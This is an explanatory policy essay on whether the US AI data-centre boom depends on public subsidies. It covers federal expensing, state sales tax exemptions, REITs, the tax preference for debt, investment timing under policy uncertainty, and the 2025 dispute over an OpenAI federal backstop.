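Two groups that disagree about tax policy both doubt that the AI expansion depends on subsidies. Critics of the tax breaks call them a windfall for rich companies and want to end them. Defenders of neutral taxation, mostly at free-market think tanks, want to keep the largest breaks because they don't regard them as subsidies. Both groups could be right, because the critics' claim is about what firms would do without the money, while the defenders' is about how governments should tax any business.

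### The windfall argument

Companies can't run cloud or AI services without data centres, so they have a strong reason to build them whether or not a state helps to pay. Good Jobs First, a research group that tracks public money given to businesses, makes this argument in *Shutting Down Data Center Subsidies*. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), by the Senate Finance Committee's Democratic staff, makes a similar case at the federal level. It puts hyperscalers' spending on data centres at roughly $700 billion for the year and calls the tax incentives unnecessary. Some Republicans agree. In Virginia's Senate, seven joined 21 Democrats in voting to end a sales tax exemption worth a projected $1.6 billion a year. *Virginia has a data center boon* (Diaz and Levy, 2026) quotes one Republican senator, Richard Stuart, as saying that repeal "ain't going to slow this train down one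 iota".

Competition is a better reason than wealth to expect AI firms to build without subsidies. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and is worth $13 billion to a hyperscaler, partly because the company would otherwise lose customers to a rival with more compute. The company gains $3 billion without a subsidy and $3.6 billion with a $600 million tax break, so it builds in either case. Critics often point to the companies' wealth instead. Groz (2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and the bank JPMorgan Chase together hold close to half a trillion dollars in cash reserves. But wealth alone is weak evidence, because a rich company will still turn down a project that earns too little.

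Shortages of power and land strengthen the argument. *AI First* (Yau, Haugen and colleagues, 2026) describes access to electricity as the main obstacle to new data centres. If a utility can connect only 500 megawatts and firms want 1,500, they will build 500 megawatts' worth with or without a tax break. The tax break will raise their profits or the price they bid for land that has a grid connection. *AI First* also counts 48 projects, worth $156 billion, that local opposition helped to block or stall in 2025. A tax break wouldn't have removed that obstacle unless it persuaded residents to drop their opposition.

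The Data Center Coalition, which represents large technology companies, disagrees. It told Virginia that ending the exemption would "effectively halt investment". The coalition and Stuart could both be partly right, since companies might leave Virginia and build the same amount in other states. Walczak, who defends the equipment exemption, wrote in 2025 that the investments were coming and that the only question was where. The libertarian Reason Foundation goes further in *Data center taxation should be guided by sound policy, not short-term gains*, arguing that states did not have to outbid each other because the boom produced enough projects to go around.

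Some critics think the subsidies cause construction, rather than being a windfall for firms that would have built anyway. AI Now Institute's *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators* calls for an end to full expensing and to state and local tax breaks for data centres, so that public money does not underwrite "speculative AI growth". Yau and colleagues attribute the boom to political decisions that include subsidies and low taxes. If they are right, ending the support would slow construction, which they would welcome. Their argument and the windfall argument can't both be true of the same dollar.

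### What the four largest builders saved

The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a think tank that favours higher corporate taxes, compiles companies' tax disclosures. ITEP's *Corporate Tax Avoidance* calculates the tax each company avoided in 2025 as:

tax avoided = 21 percent of US profit − federal income tax paid

The table gives the results for the four largest builders, in billions of dollars. A dash means that ITEP lists no figure.

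| Company | US profit | Tax avoided | Depreciation | Research write-offs | Research credit | Stock options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 144.4 | 19.0 | 3.3 | – | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Microsoft | 100.9 | 18.7 | 12.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 | – |
| Amazon | 89.0 | 17.5 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Meta | 79.4 | 13.9 | 4.9 | 12.6 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Total | 413.7 | 69.1 | 26.7 | 18.2 | 9.9 | 9.5 |

Alphabet also saved $3.9 billion through a deduction for export income from intellectual property. The listed tax breaks don't add up to the tax each company avoided, because companies don't itemise everything and some rules raise their tax. Meta's listed tax breaks come to $25.7 billion, nearly twice the tax it avoided.

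About two-thirds of the itemised savings are deferred taxes. Depreciation and research write-offs, which total $44.9 billion, let a company take deductions now that it would otherwise take later. The research credit, the stock option deduction and Alphabet's export deduction, which total $23.3 billion, are taxes the companies will never pay. The companies' own accounts fit this split fairly well. Awesome Capital (2026) puts deferred taxes for 2025 at over $11 billion for Amazon and over $18 billion for Meta, and the two deferral columns give $10.5 billion and $17.5 billion. Alphabet deferred about $8 billion, so some of its deferral must come from items that ITEP doesn't list.

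A deferred tax can stay unpaid for a long time. Wamhoff and Gardner (2026) point out in *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes* that a company that keeps investing can replace each deferral with a new one as it falls due. The total deferred tax grows as long as the company's spending on equipment grows, and shrinks only when the company cuts back.

### Support as a share of capital spending

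Good Jobs First estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $360 billion on capital in a year, mostly on US data centres, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Cloudy Data, Costly Deals*. Dividing the tax savings by that sum gives very different answers depending on which savings count:

| What counts as support | Amount | Share of capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| All federal tax avoided | $69.1 billion | 19% |
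| Tax deferred through depreciation | $26.7 billion | 7% |
| Value of that delay to the companies | about $4 billion | 1% |
| State and local sales tax exemptions, upper limit | about $21 billion | 6% |

The 19 percent figure far overstates support for building, because much of it comes from savings on research and stock options that a company would keep even if it cancelled a data centre. The 7 percent figure measures how much cash the deferral freed up in one year. The third row estimates the deferral's lasting value from the earlier server example, in which postponing $168 million of tax was worth $26 million, or about 15 cents per dollar postponed.

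The last row applies the first-year sales tax rate on Walczak's model data centre, about 5.8 percent of the investment, to the four companies' spending. It assumes they spent all their money in places that would otherwise charge the average rate. State budgets suggest a lower figure. AutoInformed reports that Georgia expects to lose $2.5 billion in fiscal 2026. Adding Virginia's $1.6 billion and Ohio's $1.5 billion gives $5.6 billion, or about 1.6 percent of the four companies' spending. However, other operators receive part of that money, and other states lose revenue too.

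Lasting support therefore comes to perhaps 3 to 7 percent of the four companies' capital spending. The cash relief in a single year is larger, at about 9 to 13 percent. The Texas figure was similar, at roughly 9 percent, but it covered only the after-tax cost of fully exempt servers, not buildings or foreign sites.

These are rough estimates. The $360 billion may not cover the same months as the tax figures, and Microsoft's financial year ends in June. The depreciation savings include equipment outside data centres. The estimates leave out property tax abatements and cheap power, and *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026) cites a Good Jobs First finding that at least 14 states failed to disclose what their data-centre tax breaks cost them. As a partial check, *AI tax breaks draw Warren probe of Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (Almazora, 2026) gives Meta's 2025 capital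 spending as $72 billion, so its depreciation savings come to 6.8 percent of that spending, close to the average for the four companies.

### Why defenders say expensing is not a subsidy

A company deducts wages in the year it pays them. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Cato Institute tax analyst Michel (2026) argues that letting it deduct the cost of machines in the same way treats the two expenses equally. Michel sees spreading the deduction for machines over several years as the distortion.

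Suppose a company spends $100 million of its own money on servers that earn $108 million a year later and are then worthless. Its investors require a return of 8 percent, so before tax the project just breaks even. With full expensing at a 21 percent tax rate, the company immediately saves $21 million in tax, which leaves $79 million at stake. It later pays $22.7 million in tax on the $108 million and keeps $85.3 million. That is still an 8 percent return on the $79 million, so the tax doesn't change whether the project is worth doing.

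If the company has to wait a year for the deduction, it puts in the full $100 million. It later pays tax on $8 million of profit and keeps $106.3 million, a return of only 6.3 percent. Michel wants to avoid this penalty on investment, which would lead the company to turn down a project that broke even before tax.

The result changes when the company borrows. Suppose it borrows the whole $100 million at 8 percent and can also deduct the interest. It again saves $21 million of tax at once. A year later, the $108 million of earnings repays the loan with interest, and the company owes $21 million of tax on the $100 million left after deducting interest. It has invested none of its own money and has had $21 million interest-free for a year. Expensing has made a break-even project profitable, which is a subsidy by the defenders' own test. US law limits interest deductions, so companies can't always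 do this, but the neutrality argument still fits a hyperscaler spending its own cash better than a developer financed with debt.

Much of the disagreement is about what to compare expensing with. Wamhoff and Gardner compare it with a tax that spreads deductions over the time equipment takes to wear out. The Tax Policy Center's *The House Tax Bill Upends the 2017 Corporate Tax Bargain* calls expensing a "tax expenditure", the usual term for a subsidy delivered through the tax code, and says that it favours firms that need a lot of equipment. But even on that view, if a company replaces its AI servers after three years, a five-year schedule is too slow, and part of the effect of expensing is to correct that schedule.

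The defenders are also right that expensing is open to every industry. Data centres do slightly worse than factories under the 2025 law, because manufacturers can deduct the cost of a new factory building immediately, while the owners of most other buildings must spread it over three to four decades. But a general rule can matter most to the companies that spend the most on equipment, so AI firms might build less without expensing whether or not it counts as a subsidy.

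### Property trusts

A real estate investment trust, or REIT, is a company that owns property and can deduct the dividends it pays if it distributes at least 90 percent of its taxable income. Its investors then pay the tax on those dividends, and the trust pays little or none. In a data centre, the trust can own the building, the cooling plant and the power equipment, while a taxable company owns the servers.

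The Cato Institute defends this as a partial fix for double taxation. An ordinary corporation pays 21 percent on its profit, and its shareholders then pay up to 23.8 percent on what they receive. An investor in the top bracket keeps $60.20 of every $100 in rent profit earned through a corporation, and $66.60 if the profit passes through a trust. The trust investor keeps more only because a separate rule exempts 20 percent of a trust's dividends from income tax. Without that rule, the investor would keep $59.20.

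Cato accepts that the 20 percent rule is untidy but objects to taking trust status away from one industry, as Senator Ron Wyden proposes for privately held trusts with large data centres. The tax treatment of trusts and corporations looks less even for a pension fund that owes no income tax, because it would bear the 21 percent tax if it invested through a corporation and almost none if it invested through a trust. Private trusts may therefore give developers cheaper financing, even though other property owners can use the same structure.

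### Taxes on equipment and the breaks that defenders would end

The case for exempting data centres from sales tax starts with a comparison to manufacturing. Walczak's *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* reports that 46 states either exempt manufacturing machinery automatically or have no general sales tax. For data-centre equipment the number is 38, but only two states exempt every data centre automatically, and most of the rest set conditions. Walczak argues that data centres therefore get slightly worse treatment than factories, and that states invited the current backlash by presenting a normal tax rule as an incentive.

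Walczak's main concern is pyramiding, in which the same product is taxed several times. If a state taxes servers, a cloud provider charges a grocer more, and the grocer raises its prices. Shoppers then pay part of the server tax, even in a state that exempts food. Critics answer that many cloud services also escape sales tax, so exempting the servers too can leave much of the supply chain untaxed. Walczak replies that most data-centre output goes into products that other businesses sell, and that free services to consumers make up only about 15 percent of it.

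The conditions attached to the subsidies seem to achieve little. Illinois requires each subsidised data centre to create at least 20 jobs, and The Bond Buyer reports that 22 of the 27 created exactly 20. Either the companies did the minimum or the state set a target that a data centre would meet anyway.

The defenders do regard some tax breaks as favours. Cato calls the research credit a subsidy and wants Congress to repeal it for every firm. It objects to Opportunity Zones because they cut capital gains tax only in chosen places. Walczak finds special property tax abatements hard to justify, since property tax applies broadly and falls on data centres as it does on other businesses. Abatements can be large, so ending them would still cost some developers a lot.

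Both sides also agree that one of the biggest federal savings is a windfall. The 2025 law let companies quickly deduct research costs left over from earlier years. In *The “Windfall” Narrative Around OBBBA Expensing Misses the Point*, Michel concedes that a tax cut can't change past decisions, but he puts this windfall at only about 6 percent of the ten-year cost of the law's expensing rules. It was a much larger share of what the technology companies saved in 2025, and probably accounts for most of Meta's $12.6 billion. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a think tank, notes that companies can owe a 15 percent minimum tax when the profits they report to shareholders far exceed their taxable income. Meta said this tax would reduce its savings from the 2025 law by about $16 billion. The Treasury has since proposed a rule that may restore most of those lost savings, according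 to Wamhoff and Gardner.

### What would happen if the support ended

If AI firms would build without the subsidies, governments could withdraw them quickly without much effect on construction. Losing their whole depreciation saving in 2025 would have cost the four largest builders $26.7 billion in cash, about 6 percent of their US profits. They might have covered this by borrowing more or buying back fewer shares. The argument also depends on the boom keeping the value of data centres above their cost. Without a $600 million tax break, a data centre that costs $10 billion is still worth building if it will be worth $13 billion, but not if it will be worth $9.7 billion.

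Defenders of full expensing expect repeal to reduce investment somewhat, because equipment would cost more after tax, but their own estimate of the damage is small. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, find that Senator Mark Warner's bill to end full expensing for many AI data centres would shrink the US economy by less than 0.05 percent in the long run. They estimate that the government would collect $6.9 billion more in 2027 than under current law, but slightly less from 2034, because companies would take the same deductions later.

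That timing could make a sudden repeal harder on companies than the lasting value of expensing suggests. Consider a profitable company that buys $1 billion of servers every year. It has already deducted its old servers in full, and after repeal it can deduct only 20 percent of the new ones in the first year. Using the standard five-year schedule, its extra tax would be:

| Year after repeal | Deductions allowed | Extra tax |
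|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 million | $168 million |
| 2 | $520 million | $101 million |
| 3 | $712 million | $60 million |
| 4 | $827 million | $36 million |
| 5 | $942 million | $12 million |
| 6 | $1,000 million | $0 |

The company pays about $378 million more over five years, almost half of that in the first year. It gets the money back only when it buys fewer servers. A gradual phase-out would help, but letting the company keep the old rule for past purchases wouldn't, because it has already taken those deductions.

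Some projects and firms can depend heavily on support even when the average share is small. Walczak's model data centre makes a profit of $33 million a year on $1 billion of investment. Sales tax on replacement equipment would take 29 percent of that profit, and the first year's tax would equal almost two years' profit. The Tax Foundation warns that the tax could turn a profit into a loss for the most advanced centres, which replace servers more often. Walczak assumes that the operator bears the whole tax, but operators could probably pass some of it on to customers when compute is scarce.

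Individual sites can receive far more than the average. Meta is getting $3.3 billion in tax breaks for a $10 billion data centre in Louisiana (Angelo, 2026, *Meta’s $10 billion Louisiana data center is getting $3.3 billion*). That is a third of the project's stated cost, although the savings probably arrive over many years and may also cover replacement servers.

Research from before the AI boom suggests that small firms and those short of cash respond most to tax changes. Michel cites a study by Zwick and Mahon, who found that faster deductions in the 2000s raised investment in eligible equipment by 10 to 17 percent, with the strongest response among these firms. The S Corporation Association (2026), which represents private businesses, says expensing lets such firms buy equipment now and pay the tax later, when the equipment is earning money.

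Developers that are still losing money gain little from early deductions, but they save the full sales tax on every server they buy. Ending federal expensing would therefore mainly affect profitable companies that can absorb the loss, while ending a state sales tax exemption would also affect developers that have no profits to absorb it.

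## The case that public support makes the expansion fragile

Some critics argue that public support, besides handing firms a windfall, leads them to borrow heavily, build before they know whether they need the capacity, and take risks they expect the government to cover. Firms would then have commitments they couldn't easily escape if AI revenue fell short or the support ended.

### How tax rules favour debt

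A company can deduct the interest it pays to lenders but not the dividends it pays to shareholders. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* (November 2026) argues that the US tax code subsidises borrowing for AI data centres and so increases financial risk. The subsidy comes from combining full expensing with interest deductions, as in the earlier example of servers bought entirely on credit. *Corporate tax reform in the wake of the 2025 tax law* (Gale, Looney and Patel, 2026) points out that this combination can push the effective tax rate below zero.

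Suppose a company buys $100 million of servers that last one year. It pays 21 percent tax and borrows at 7 percent. Expensing saves it $21 million at once, so it needs to borrow only $79 million. A year later the servers have earned $105.53 million. The company deducts $5.53 million of interest, pays $21 million of tax on the remaining $100 million, and has $84.53 million left. That is exactly what it owes on the loan. The project breaks even with a return of about 5.5 percent, although the lender charges 7 percent:

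break-even return = interest rate × (1 − tax rate) = 7% × 0.79 = 5.53%

The marginal effective tax rate is the share of a break-even project's return that goes in tax. Here it is negative, because the lender receives a higher rate than the project earns and the government makes up the difference:

(5.53% − 7%) / 5.53% = −27%

Neither tax rule alone would produce this result. The table shows the project's break-even return, assuming shareholders also require 7 percent.

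| | Company uses its own money | Company borrows everything |
|---|---|---|
| Deducts the cost as the servers wear out | 8.9% | 7.0% |
| Deducts the cost at once | 7.0% | 5.5% |

The example leaves out inflation, state taxes and any tax that lenders pay on their interest. It also assumes that the company can deduct all its interest and has enough profit from other business to use the first-year deduction immediately. Without such profit, the company has to borrow the full $100 million and breaks even at 7 percent. The tax advantage of debt therefore goes mainly to profitable borrowers such as Meta, and much less to young companies that have to borrow. A young company can get some of this advantage by leasing servers from a profitable owner, who takes the deductions and may charge a lower rent.

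### How large the advantage is

Thomas Brosy and Elena Patel of the Tax Policy Center estimate that computer equipment bought with borrowed money faces an effective tax rate of −46 percent, according to *What a Negative 46 Percent Tax Rate Means (And Does Not Mean)* (Pomerleau 2026). That rate applies only to the return on a project that just breaks even, and a company still pays tax on anything it earns above that. A German stock-market article, *KI-Rechenzentren auf Pump*, is therefore too broad when it describes the state as adding 46 cents to every dollar earned.

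Effective tax rates like this one are also very sensitive to inflation. With 2 percent inflation, the lender in the example earns 5 percent after inflation and the project needs to earn only 3.53 percent. The rate drops from −27 to −42 percent, although the gap between the two returns is still about 1.5 percentage points.

That gap is small compared with the cost of replacing servers. If servers lose 20 percent of their value a year, a company using its own money needs them to earn 27 percent of their price in the first year. A company that borrows needs 25.5 percent, or about 5 percent less. *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* (Brosy 2025) cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that investment rises by 0.7 percent when the cost of using equipment falls by 1 percent. On that estimate, the advantage of debt would raise server investment by roughly 4 percent.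 Zwick and Mahon's study of earlier tax breaks found a response two to three times as strong, which would imply 8 to 11 percent. Either increase is far too small to explain why the largest builders are spending three times what they spent two years ago.

The law also limits interest deductions to 30 percent of a company's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (the gradual write-off of assets such as patents). If $1 billion of servers earn $270 million in a year, the company can deduct up to $81 million of interest. That covers the $70 million of interest on a $1 billion loan at 7 percent. At 12 percent the interest is $120 million, and the company has to carry $39 million forward to later years. From 2022 to 2024 companies had to subtract depreciation before applying the 30 percent, which hurt owners of short-lived equipment. With $200 million of depreciation, the limit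 in this example would have been $21 million.

The current limit on interest deductions rarely matters for most companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) assumes that corporations deduct about 98 percent of their interest. It puts the effective tax rate on corporate equipment at −21 percent when financed with debt and 9 percent when financed with shareholders' money. The 9 percent rate is positive because it includes the tax shareholders pay. Ordinary commercial buildings, which don't qualify for expensing, face rates of about 3 and 27 percent respectively, so debt lowers the tax on them but doesn't produce a net subsidy.

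Other rules reduce the benefit for some large firms. The 2025 law made it harder for US multinationals to deduct interest by excluding global income from the calculation, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Companies Rethink US Debt Placement After GOP Tax Law* (2026). Some of these firms are reconsidering how much to borrow in the United States.

### Does the tax advantage explain the borrowing?

The tax preference for debt is much older than the AI boom and used to be larger. Brosy calculates that the average effective tax rate on debt-financed corporate investment was below −20 percent in 2017. It rose to nearly 10 percent in 2018, after Congress cut the corporate tax rate and limited interest deductions. The tax incentive to borrow was therefore stronger when the big technology firms could easily pay for data centres out of their sales. Their recent borrowing probably has more to do with spending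 outgrowing their cash flow than with the tax preference.

Research on whether the 2018 limit reduced borrowing has produced mixed results. Brosy describes a study of firm-level tax data by Richmond, Goodman and Isen, who found no economically significant effect on investment or borrowing. Carrizosa, Gaertner and Lynch found that the most affected firms reduced their debt by an amount equal to 7.6 percent of their assets. The first study covers 2013 to 2019, when interest rates were low, so firms may respond more strongly now.

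Even a modest push towards debt can matter, because borrowers have to pay their lenders even in bad years. Consider a $10 billion data centre that earns $900 million a year after running costs. If earnings fall by 40 percent, to $540 million, an owner who paid cash has made a poor investment but faces no emergency. An owner who borrowed $8 billion at 7 percent owes $560 million a year in interest and has to find money elsewhere or default.

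Gale and colleagues would remove the preference for borrowing by ending interest deductions and extending expensing to buildings. Borrowers and cash buyers would then both break even at a 7 percent return. The bills in Congress that would end expensing for data centres would instead make the centres more expensive and slightly strengthen the incentive to borrow. They would move companies from the bottom row of the table above to the top one, where borrowing lowers the break-even return by 1.9 percentage points instead of 1.5.

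Ending interest deductions could itself be an abrupt reversal. A company that had already borrowed $1 billion at 7 percent would pay an extra $14.7 million in tax a year. Congress could avoid this by exempting existing loans from the change.

### Building before demand is clear

A firm that no longer needs a data centre can resell the servers, though perhaps for very little if its rivals are selling too. It can't recover most of what it spent on foundations, cooling and power lines. Economists call such an investment irreversible. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) that a firm should demand a higher return before making an irreversible investment, because building now means giving up the valuable chance to wait and learn more.

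Suppose a firm can build a data centre for $1 billion. In a year, the firm will know whether demand for AI is strong, making the centre worth $1.5 billion, or weak, making it worth $700 million. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the centre is worth $1.1 billion on average and building now brings an expected gain of $100 million. If the firm waits, it will build only if demand is strong. It then has an even chance of gaining $500 million in a year, which is worth about $227 million today at a 10 percent discount rate. Waiting is better, although building now is profitable on average. The firm should build at once only if the centre's expected value is at least about $1.33 billion, a third more than its cost.

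A tax credit that may soon disappear can reverse this decision. Suppose the government pays $150 million towards the data centre. The gain from building now rises to $250 million. If the credit is permanent, waiting is worth $295 million, so the firm still waits. If the credit is certain to end within the year, waiting is worth only the original $227 million, and the firm builds now. The firm switches to building now when it thinks the chance of repeal is above two in three.

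*Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy* (Hassett and Metcalf, 1994) found in a formal model that the fear of losing a tax credit can lead firms to invest sooner. Earlier research had shown that uncertain prices lead firms to delay investment. Unlike those prices, tax rates tend to stay the same for years and then change in a large jump, so a firm that fears losing a credit has a reason to invest while it lasts.

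The rush makes the industry more fragile because every firm is betting on the same demand for AI. With a permanent credit, ten firms in the position just described would all wait, and would build only if demand turned out to be strong. If they expected repeal, all ten would build now. There would then be an even chance that demand is weak and each firm owns a data centre worth $700 million that cost it $850 million after the credit. Even if demand were strong, the firms would already have built what they would otherwise have built the following year, so builders and equipment makers would then get fewer orders.

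### When uncertainty causes a pause instead

Stokey's *Wait-and-See* (2013) reaches the opposite result. In her model, firms know a tax change is coming but not what the new rate will be. They stop investing until they find out, then catch up in a short boom, which is larger when the new rate is lower.

The two models differ mainly in whether building early protects the firm. A firm that claims a credit before repeal usually keeps it, so it has a reason to hurry. Stokey examines a tax on revenue, which a firm pays regardless of when it built, so hurrying gains it nothing. Senator Wyden's draft bill, as described in the Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy*, contains both kinds of change. It would end expensing for data centres and tax their revenue at a low rate that is still undecided. Firms would have a reason to buy servers before expensing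 ends, but also a reason to hold off because of the revenue tax.

Stokey also assumes that no one else can take the project while the firm waits. AI firms often compete for the same land and grid connections. In the earlier example without a credit, waiting is worth $227 million only if the site is still available. If the firm sees more than a 56 percent chance that a rival will take the site, it does better to build now. Competition can therefore lead firms to build too early even without government support.

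How much a threatened repeal speeds up construction depends on what firms stand to lose. Brosy reports that Zwick and Mahon looked for firms bringing purchases forward to catch temporary expensing and found little sign of it. This makes sense, because expensing was worth only 2.6 cents per dollar of servers in the earlier calculation, and few firms would buy a server they didn't need to save so little. The chip credit is worth 35 percent, so its deadline this December is more likely to cause a rush, as the expiry of wind credits did for US wind farms, although a firm can meet the deadline by committing just 5 percent of a factory's cost.

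Most of the spending goes to servers, which wear out within a few years, so a firm that has bought too many can shrink by not replacing them. This makes the problem smaller than the phrase "irreversible investment" suggests. Buildings and long leases are harder to get out of, and some of the leases that the Federal Reserve counted will probably outlast the first servers in the leased buildings.

### When firms expect a rescue

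The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the idea of the soft budget constraint in the 1970s and developed it in *Economics of Shortage* (1980). A firm with a hard budget constraint has to cover its costs or close. Kornai saw that state-owned firms in socialist Hungary rarely closed, because the government kept rescuing unprofitable ones with subsidies, tax relief and easy loans. Managers came to expect these rescues, so they were less careful about costs and kept asking for new investment, since someone else would bear the loss if it failed.

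A government can end up in this position without intending to. Suppose a developer has spent $10 billion on a data centre and runs out of money. The unfinished site would sell for $1 billion. Spending another $4 billion would complete it and make it worth $6 billion. That leaves $2 billion after the extra spending, more than the site would sell for unfinished, so a government that wants the capacity has a reason to pay. But no one should have started a project that costs $14 billion and is worth $6 billion. If developers and their lenders expect a rescue, they may start it anyway.

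The expectation of a rescue works like a subsidy even if the government never pays. Suppose lenders can earn 5 percent safely, and they think a borrower has a 10 percent chance of defaulting within a year, in which case they would get back half their loan. They need to charge about 11.1 percent to earn 5 percent on average. If they believe the government would repay them in full in half of all defaults, they can charge 7.9 percent. A single convincing statement from the White House could remove that discount of about 3 percentage points the next time the borrower needed a loan. An implied promise is probably the quickest form of support to withdraw, because withdrawing it takes no vote.

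### The dispute over an OpenAI backstop

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that the government could help finance AI computing. *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* (Wheeler, 2025) quotes her on a federal "backstop" and a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen". With a guarantee, taxpayers would repay the lenders if OpenAI or its partners couldn't.

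Friar withdrew the remark within hours. She wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had muddied her point (Dataconomy, 2025). The next day David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He said the country had at least five major companies building the most advanced models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. He wanted the government to make permits and power generation easier instead. Altman then wrote that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters" (Tom's Hardware, 2025). On November 7, unnamed officials said the administration had no plans to consider a backstop (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

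These denials did not satisfy everyone. OpenAI's letter the month before had asked for loan guarantees for manufacturers, so the company was rejecting guarantees for its own data centres but not for its suppliers. Senator Warren suggested in her letter to the White House, published by the Senate Banking Committee, that OpenAI might be deliberately tying itself to the government and the wider economy so that officials would have to rescue it. Her letter gives no evidence of such a plan. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, rejects the comparison with banks and argues that no technology company is too big to fail.

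Sacks's argument works for AI models, since customers can switch to another lab, but it works less well for debts. If OpenAI could not pay for the compute it had agreed to buy, a rival lab would not take over the bill, and the loss would fall on cloud companies, developers and their lenders. The pressure for a rescue would probably come from those lenders, some of which are life insurers.

OpenAI's later proposal for strategic compute, made in 2026, would have the government buy a reserve of computing power instead of guaranteeing loans. The reserve could still work as a rescue if officials bought surplus capacity in a slump. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicts that AI companies will seek more defence contracts if the boom ends, because government spending would be more reliable than consumer demand. But Congress is considering bills that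 would take tax breaks away from data centres, which gives little reason to count on a rescue.

There is little sign so far that lenders count on a government bailout. Young cloud companies pay much higher interest than hyperscalers, which would be odd if lenders expected the government to repay them. The government's stake in Intel shows that it will put money into a struggling technology company for security reasons, but Intel owns chip factories that would be very hard to replace.

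### Which builders could pay their own way

The companies doing most of the building could slow down without defaulting. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made $130.65 billion in capital expenditures in the first quarter of 2026, 71 percent more than a year earlier, West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee. The five firms in the PYMNTS figures are borrowing to build faster, and most of them could stop borrowing. They could have closed their latest quarterly cash shortfall by cutting capital spending by about 14 percent. If the four largest builders together owed $500 billion at 5 percent, the interest would be $25 billion a year, or about 6 percent of their US profits in 2025.

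Some of the profits that look reassuring come from the boom itself. The Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch* reports that US corporate earnings before tax grew by $1.2 trillion, or 30 percent, in a year, and attributes the rise to spending on AI infrastructure. When Microsoft buys chips, Nvidia records most of the price as profit at once, while Microsoft spreads the cost over several years. A cutback would therefore hurt Nvidia's profits quickly, though Google's advertising and Microsoft's office software would still bring in money.

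Other builders have much less to fall back on:

| Builder | Main source of money | Tax advantage of debt | If AI revenue falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | Sales of other products, with some borrowing | Large, because they have profits to deduct from | They can build less and still pay their lenders |
| Young cloud companies | Loans against chips and customer contracts | Small until they earn profits | They may be unable to renew their loans |
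| Developers | Loans against leases | Small, because they mostly own buildings | They depend on their tenants to keep paying rent |
| AI labs | Investors' money and sales | Small while they lose money | They may be unable to pay for compute they agreed to buy |

Young cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Crusoe have borrowed against their chips, which lose value quickly. Oracle falls between them and the hyperscalers because it earns steady profits from business software but has borrowed heavily to build data centres for OpenAI and others.

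The labs rely more on investors than on lenders, but their promises to buy compute are much like debt. *After the AI Crash* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI expected to spend more cash than it brought in until 2030, and that Anthropic expected a small profit no sooner than 2029. In 2025, OpenAI's revenue was $13 billion and Anthropic's was $4 billion. The AI Now Institute's *Protect the Public from AI Data Center-Fueled Economic Collapse* warns that a few buyers account for much of the market, so trouble at one could spread to its suppliers and investors. Hyperscalers have some exposure too, because they invest in the labs and sell to them.

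Even a modest tax change can require a lot of cash from a company that relies on loans. Suppose a young cloud company buys $1 billion of servers, borrowing $700 million against them and putting in $300 million of its own. If Texas ended its sales tax exemption before the purchase, the company would owe another $62.5 million. Lenders may refuse to finance the tax, because it gives them nothing to resell if the company defaults. The company would then need 21 percent more of its own money for the same servers, whereas a hyperscaler could pay the tax out of a few hours' sales.

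## Does public support decide whether data centres are built, or only where?

In 2019, Virginia's legislative auditors credited a sales tax exemption with up to 90 percent of the activity at the data centres that used it. In 2025, researchers in Georgia put the figure for their own state's exemption at 30 percent. Both figures describe what one state would lose if it alone withdrew its exemption. A project that Virginia loses may go to Ohio, so the figures do not show that the AI expansion across the whole country depends heavily on public support.

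### How evaluators estimate the counterfactual share

Nobody can count the data centres a state would have had without its exemption, so evaluators estimate the number by asking companies, working out how much the exemption changes costs, or comparing places with and without an exemption.

Company representatives told the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which evaluates programmes for Virginia's legislature, that the exemption was the deciding factor between sites with similar costs. They had a reason to say so, since JLARC was judging whether the exemption worked. The 90 percent figure comes from a cost calculation in JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019). JLARC estimated that the exemption was worth 21 percent of the data centres' operating costs over 20 years, then applied a scale by the economist Timothy Bartik that converts the size of an incentive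 into the share of activity it is likely to cause.

The commission warned that this method includes only costs. The answer also depends on which costs go into the percentage. By the commission's figures, the exemption cost the state $33 per $1,000 of capital investment, or 3.3 percent, which seems much less decisive than 21 percent. Bartik's 2018 review found that typical state and local incentives tip between 2 and 25 percent of decisions, though most incentives are much smaller than this one.

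Five years later, JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) gave no percentage. It said that tax exemptions probably affect where data centres are built, but that the effect can't be measured precisely. It noted that the two main US markets without an exemption, in California and northern New Jersey, are small for markets so close to customers. Factors other than taxes may explain this. *State of the Data Center Industry* (Williams and Kilani, 2018), a study for Washington State, described a shortage of land in Silicon Valley and said that power in California could cost more than three times as much as in Washington.

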